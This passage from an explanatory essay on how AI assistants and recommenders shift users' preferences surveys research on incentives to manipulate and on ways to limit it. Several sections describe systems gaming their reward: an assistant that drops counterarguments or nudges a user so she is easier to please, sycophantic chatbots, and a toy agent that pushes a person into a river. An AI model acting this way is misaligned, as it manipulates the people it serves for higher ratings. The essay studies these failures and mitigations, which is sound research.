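The last position holds that preventing people from changing is the worse failure. If assistants had existed in 1900, many would have learned from their users that women shouldn't vote. Assistants that acted on this view and reassured users who doubted it would have passed every test based on initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case involving one person, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when his therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot then encourages these patterns, although he would otherwise have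 come to question them.

Adaptive preferences are a further reason not to treat people's existing preferences as the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people adjust their wishes to what their circumstances allow. Someone who has never been free to work may say that she doesn't want to. If an assistant simply accepts this, it helps keep her in that position. Kanwal and Tran likewise accept that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without it is a poor test when people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

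But any would-be reformer can use this argument. A company can justify steering its users' values by saying they need room to grow, and nobody can be sure in advance which changes will be progress. Slowing a change is also less serious than preventing it. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, assistants that learned from people's past values delayed adaptation but did not prevent it. A delay gives people time to argue about a change, though it also prolongs the harm that the old values do to some of them.

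So the position is more convincing as a warning against preventing change than as permission to promote it. An assistant can leave room for people to change by presenting arguments they haven't heard and not discouraging their doubts, without choosing which preferences they should end up with.

### Consensus, division and extremisation

These positions also apply to a population, such as the six neighbours who disagreed about rent caps. The neighbours started in two groups. They reached consensus with the pooled assistant, stayed divided with the mirroring one, and moved almost to the ends of the scale with the leading one.

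| What matters | Consensus at 0.5 | Division preserved | Extremisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying with initial preferences | Fails, since each person moves by 0.187 | Passes | Fails, since each person moves by 0.267 in 24 updates |
| A legitimate process | Passes if people heard each other's reasons | Passes if nothing hid the other side's case | Passes if balanced evidence moved them |
| Later endorsement | Passes if they are glad to agree | Passes if they are content to differ | Passes if they approve of their new views |
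| Norms of good assistance | Fails if the assistant hid real disagreement | Fails if it merely echoed them | Fails if it exaggerated their views to please them |
| Room to change | Fails if dissent becomes harder | Fails if they would otherwise have changed | Fails if they can no longer hear objections |

Only the first row lets us judge from the opinions alone whether the change is a failure, and even that judgment changes if we compare the opinions with what they would have been without the learner. Sîrbu and colleagues found that a feed that mostly pairs similar people can leave two opposed groups where random meetings would have led to consensus. Someone in one of those groups may have changed her opinion less than she would have without the feed, but her lasting disagreement with the other group is still induced drift.

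Consensus can come from shared learning or from everyone trusting the same source, whether or not that source is right. On matters of taste, there may be no reason to want agreement. For example, a pooled assistant that brought everyone to like the same music would have removed a harmless difference.

People may be divided because their interests really do conflict. Tenants and landlords who understand each other can still disagree about rent caps, and an assistant that talked them into a compromise might have persuaded one side to give up something it was right to want. But if they disagree only because each side has heard only some of the facts, an assistant that keeps them divided does them a disservice.

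Extremisation can be an improvement, because on some questions the right answer lies at the end of the scale. If people start out unsure whether vaccines are safe and good evidence makes them nearly certain, they have become more extreme by learning. Many people in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle also became more certain, but of a wrong rule. A measure of extremity would rise in both cases.

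Developers can judge the drift that training on user feedback seems most likely to cause without settling the whole dispute. Suppose an assistant drops counterarguments because they lower its ratings, and its users become more fixed in the views they already held. The users didn't ask for this drift and can't see how it happened. It violates any reasonable standard for a good assistant and makes it harder for them to change their minds. The only test it might pass is their later approval, which is also what the assistant's training rewarded.

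## Training and product designs that limit drift

Developers can limit drift by changing the reward that training maximises, the choice of what to show users, or the signal that goes back into training. Users can also change how they respond. Pooling feedback and adding reference data help against particular kinds of drift, but neither measures how far a user's preferences would have moved without the system. Most other designs depend on that quantity and differ mainly in what they use as a substitute for it.

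### Scoring answers as if the user had not changed

In the two-step example, a nudge lowered the assistant's reward by 0.1 in the first step but raised it by 0.3 in the second, because the woman was then easier to please. Counting only one step removes the gain, but outer loops can bring it back, and a short horizon also favours clickbait. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon and change how training scores the later steps. They calculate each later reward using the preferences the user would have had under some default behaviour. The nudge then earns 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, against 1.2 for serving her as she is, so training no longer favours it.

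Their toy example is an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person into the river. If training instead scores every step as though the person were still on the path, the agent takes the long path, but it still takes the short one if the person ends up in the river by accident. So this method doesn't reward a system for keeping people as they are. An assistant trained this way could still adapt if the woman changed her mind about rent caps after talking to a neighbour.

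The team tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Training could reward the recommender for making users more loyal, but not for changing their tastes. Tastes still drifted, but more slowly than with ordinary training. Accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. Accurate recommendations changed them faster by returning to the same topics.

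Removing the incentive therefore does not prevent drift that occurs as a side effect, such as the woman's view hardening when she enjoys one-sided answers. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and consider the method safe only for things that are *stable*, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people face influences from many directions. This reasoning applies less to someone who takes most of her political questions to one assistant.

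The method also needs a simulator, because its later rewards depend on a situation that never occurs, in which the assistant gives one answer and the user's preferences develop as if it had given another. Experiments can't measure such rewards beyond a single step without further assumptions.

### Predicting drift before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues propose learning the simulator from records that platforms already keep. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from the items she saw and chose. A fixed formula turns those preferences into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match what users chose. To test a new recommender, the developer has it make a recommendation to the model, samples the model's choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats.

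The developer must also decide which predicted shifts are acceptable. An earlier abstract of this work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), proposes a "safe policy" that defines a trust region, a range of behaviour the developer believes is safe. The 2022 paper uses two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations, which the team calls natural shifts. The penalty depends on how much less the chosen items would have appealed to her if her preferences had followed the baseline.

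The team tested this on simulated users who chose more predictably if they developed certain tastes, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users toward those tastes. The table shows total scores for the items that users chose.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
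| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows engagement as a platform would see it. With a long horizon, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, to 8% below the short-horizon recommender's level without a penalty. The gains in the other two columns are less surprising, because the penalised training rewarded those scores directly.

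These recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves, which no company could do with real people. Training on the learned model instead gave almost as good a result. The model also ranked the recommenders correctly, but it put the unpenalised one's total at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A developer could use such a model to choose between two versions, but shouldn't trust its estimate of how much drift either would cause. The fixed formula is another weak point, because if people ignore songs they like to steer the algorithm, as some told Cen and colleagues they did, the model will infer their tastes wrongly.

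The more basic objection is that choosing a baseline is already a value judgment. If the baseline is people's initial preferences, the conversations that weakened their belief in conspiracy theories count as harmful drift. Random recommendations aren't neutral either. In Rossi and colleagues' model, a random feed moved a reader from 0.30 to 0.15 because it contained only extreme articles, so a penalty based on that feed would favour pulling her towards the centre. It's even less clear what a random answer from an assistant would be. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the penalty will discourage some harmless changes. They treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate, which is easier to defend than treating it as proof of harm.

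### Mixing items to keep a user where she began

A recommender can also limit drift through its choice of items. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes as an arrow $p_t$ of length 1 and each item as another such arrow $q_t$. The product $p_t^\top q_t$ is 1 if they point the same way and negative if she dislikes the item. After each recommendation, her tastes become

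$$p_{t+1} \;\propto\; p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t,$$

rescaled to length 1. She moves towards items she likes and away from those she dislikes, a pattern called *biased assimilation*. The number $\eta_t$ is how impressionable she is.

In this model, the recommender can very easily get high ratings by repeatedly showing a user any item she mildly likes, because she will come to love it. Suppose the item is 30° from her tastes and $\eta$ stays at 0.1. Each showing divides the tangent of the angle by 1.1, so after ten showings her tastes are about 12.5° from the item. If the recommender keeps showing each user the nearest available item, users with the same nearest item end up with the same tastes.

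Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a different reward, $p_t^\top p_0$, which is highest when she still has her initial tastes. They measure *regret*, the total shortfall from the best possible reward. If the recommender always shows the same item, regret grows in proportion to the number of recommendations unless the item matches her tastes exactly. A random mix can do much better. With one item 30° to her left and another 30° to her right, showing each half the time makes their pulls cancel on average. In general, repeated random recommendations pull her toward the leading eigenvector of the average of $q q^\top$, so the algorithm chooses probabilities that make $p_0$ that eigenvector.

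If the recommender knows $p_0$, regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations, so the average shortfall approaches zero. The proof requires a sufficiently varied set of items and a user who becomes less impressionable over time. For the two items at 30°, a thousand recommendations and 95% confidence, even with the largest constant the paper allows, the proof applies only if each recommendation moves the user by less than a ten-millionth of a unit, in which case almost any feed would leave her tastes practically unchanged. The result supports mixing items on both sides of a user's tastes, but it doesn't show how well this would work for people whose tastes change noticeably.

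Knowing $p_0$ is the harder requirement, because the recommender learns a user's tastes from her reactions to items, and each item changes the tastes behind her next reaction. A user whose tastes are now 12.5° from an item may have started there, or may have started at 30° and seen it ten times. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a recommender can use a varied enough sequence of items to distinguish her initial tastes from others close to them, if her reactions contain no noise and it knows how impressionable she is. They leave the noisy case open. If a company starts recording reactions only after years of making recommendations, those recommendations have already partly shaped the tastes it first observes.

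This design treats a user's initial preferences as the standard, with the same risk of locking her in.

### Trading engagement against polarisation

Control theory, the engineering of systems that respond to feedback, offers a way to weigh the harm of drift when choosing what to show. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, start with a feed that shows content at 1 to people with opinions above 0.5 and content at 0 to people below it. Opinions move towards the two ends. They then replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the recommendations with random content. If each recommendation moves people only slightly, the two groups settle near $1-\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon/2$. That is about 0.9 and 0.1 when a fifth of the recommendations are random, and 0.75 and 0.25 when half are.

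In the tutorial's simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, averaged over 200 runs, polarisation and engagement both fell as the share of random content rose. The direction of this trade-off curve is more informative than its height, because the authors assume engagement is proportional to opinion times recommendation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a user at 0 who gets exactly the content she agrees with therefore counts as not engaged at all. The authors also point out that people sometimes engage with content that enrages them, which the curve leaves out.

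Random content is a crude remedy because much of it will bore people. De Pasquale and colleagues recommend giving each viewpoint a minimum share of visibility and then ranking items by relevance within that constraint. A reader who likes long articles about local housing could then see one from the other side of the rent debate instead of a random post.

A more elaborate design accounts for users' influence on one another. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) presents a controller that estimates opinions from clicks and learns how a recommendation to one person affects others. In a simulation with 15 users, it produced about 1.3% more engagement and scored 9.3% lower on a measure of polarisation than a version that treated each user separately. Giving more weight to polarisation reduced engagement only slightly,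 partly because about half of the users clicked on anything close to their own views, however moderate. The researchers expect a larger reduction if everyone prefers extreme content.

The controller relies only on clicks once it is running, but its training needed 500 trials in which users saw randomly chosen positions for 100 steps and then reported their opinions. Running these trials with real people would itself influence them. The polarisation cost also assumes that moderate opinions are better. It penalises anyone below 0.25 or above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if they reached that opinion through good evidence.

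Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, add a penalty for moving people away from where their opinions would settle without recommendations. They also show how heavily a platform can weight engagement before the penalties stop working. For a single user whose opinion would otherwise settle at 0, the cost at each moment is

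$$(d+p)\,x^2 + c\,u^2 - e\,x\,u,$$

where $x$ is her opinion, $u$ the recommendation, $d$ the penalty on deviation, $p$ the penalty on polarisation, $c$ the penalty on strong recommendations, and $e$ the weight on engagement. For any opinion, the cheapest recommendation is $u = ex/2c$, which leaves a cost of $(d+p-e^2/4c)\,x^2$. If the bracket is negative, a more extreme opinion lowers the cost, and the platform has an incentive to make her more extreme despite the penalties. A platform that doubles the weight on engagement therefore needs four times the combined penalty on deviation and polarisation to stay within the limit, if $c$ stays the same.

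In some of the paper's examples beyond the limit, the best policy lets opinions grow forever, so on a scale with endpoints they would reach the extremes. In another example, no best policy exists. Mariano and Frasca describe the weights as the platform's normative choices. Their calculation assumes that the platform knows everyone's opinions and who influences whom.

### What users can do themselves

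Users can resist drift by clicking less. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model a user who reduces her chance of clicking whenever her opinion is too far from her initial one. A recommendation influences her directly only if she clicks on it. Otherwise, only her initial opinion and her friends influence her. If she starts by clicking 80% of the time and halves this each time she finds her opinion too far from her initial one, her chance of clicking is 2.5% after five halvings. They prove that this chance falls to zero if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her initial opinion. Recommendations can still influence her indirectly, through friends who keep clicking.

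Users can limit drift themselves by withdrawing when their opinions have changed more than they are willing to accept. This requires no cooperation from the platform, but users have to remember their initial opinions and notice the change. That is difficult with a flattering assistant, since people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. Users who withdraw also stop giving feedback, which leaves the system to learn from people who don't mind the drift.

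### Asking for a rating later

A developer could ask users a month later whether an answer helped them, instead of asking for a thumbs-up as soon as they have read it. Suppose a flattering answer would score 0.9 immediately and 0.4 a month later, while a balanced answer would score 0.6 immediately and 0.7 a month later. The balanced answer earns a higher reward if the later rating has more than half the weight.

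A delay gives users time to feel regret. Anthropic's study found signs of such regret among users who had acted on Claude's words. But a delay may not help users who have adopted a false belief and still approve of it, and it could even strengthen the incentive to nudge users, as in the two-step example.

The developer could ask people who started with views similar to the user's, but who haven't used the updated assistant, to judge the answers. This would approximate the path-specific score, since their preferences show roughly what hers would have been without the update. The developer could also ask her something more specific than whether she was satisfied, such as whether the assistant gave her the best argument against her view. She could check that argument against a list written by people who disagree with her.

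Later ratings are also harder to collect. De Pasquale and colleagues note that sparse data and delayed feedback make it difficult to optimise recommenders for long-term satisfaction. People who reply after a month may differ from those who don't, and a user who left because she regretted the advice is unlikely to reply.

OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily, and Meta's character team put limits on predicted thumbs-up. Both changes reduce the role of instant ratings. Neither company's account includes a measurement of whether users' opinions drifted less as a result.

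### Keeping some users off the update

To measure drift, a company could withhold each update from a randomly chosen group of users, known as a *holdout*. It would privately survey both this group and the users who receive the update, before the release and every few months afterwards. It would include people who stop using the assistant and keep all answers out of training.

The number of people needed depends mostly on how long the company waits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 39,000 people in each group. Adjusting for people's first answers reduces this to about 14,000 if first and later answers correlate at 0.8. If the difference grows by 0.02 every quarter and none of it fades, it reaches 0.08 after a year, and about 2,500 people per group are enough even without the adjustment.

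Sycophancy can leave the average opinion unchanged, so the company should also measure how far each person has moved in the direction she originally leaned, and how sure she has become. People tend to give milder answers the second time, but this won't bias the comparison because random assignment makes it equally common in both groups.

Like the feed experiments, a holdout misses drift that spreads between friends in different groups. Assigning everyone in a town or workplace to the same version reduces this problem but requires more people. With 50 participants in each workplace and a correlation of 0.02 between colleagues' opinions, the sample has to be almost twice as large.

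A holdout on the previous version measures only the drift that the update adds. To measure the effect of the whole feedback loop, the company also needs to keep some users on one version through several updates and have some randomly chosen volunteers go without an assistant for a while. Users kept on an old version miss improvements, but everyone should still get security and safety fixes.

The results would also improve the other designs by providing an observed baseline in place of random recommendations or initial preferences, and by showing whether a learned model had predicted the drift correctly. But measuring drift protects users only if the company acts on the results, so the company should decide before release how much extra drift would make it withdraw an update.
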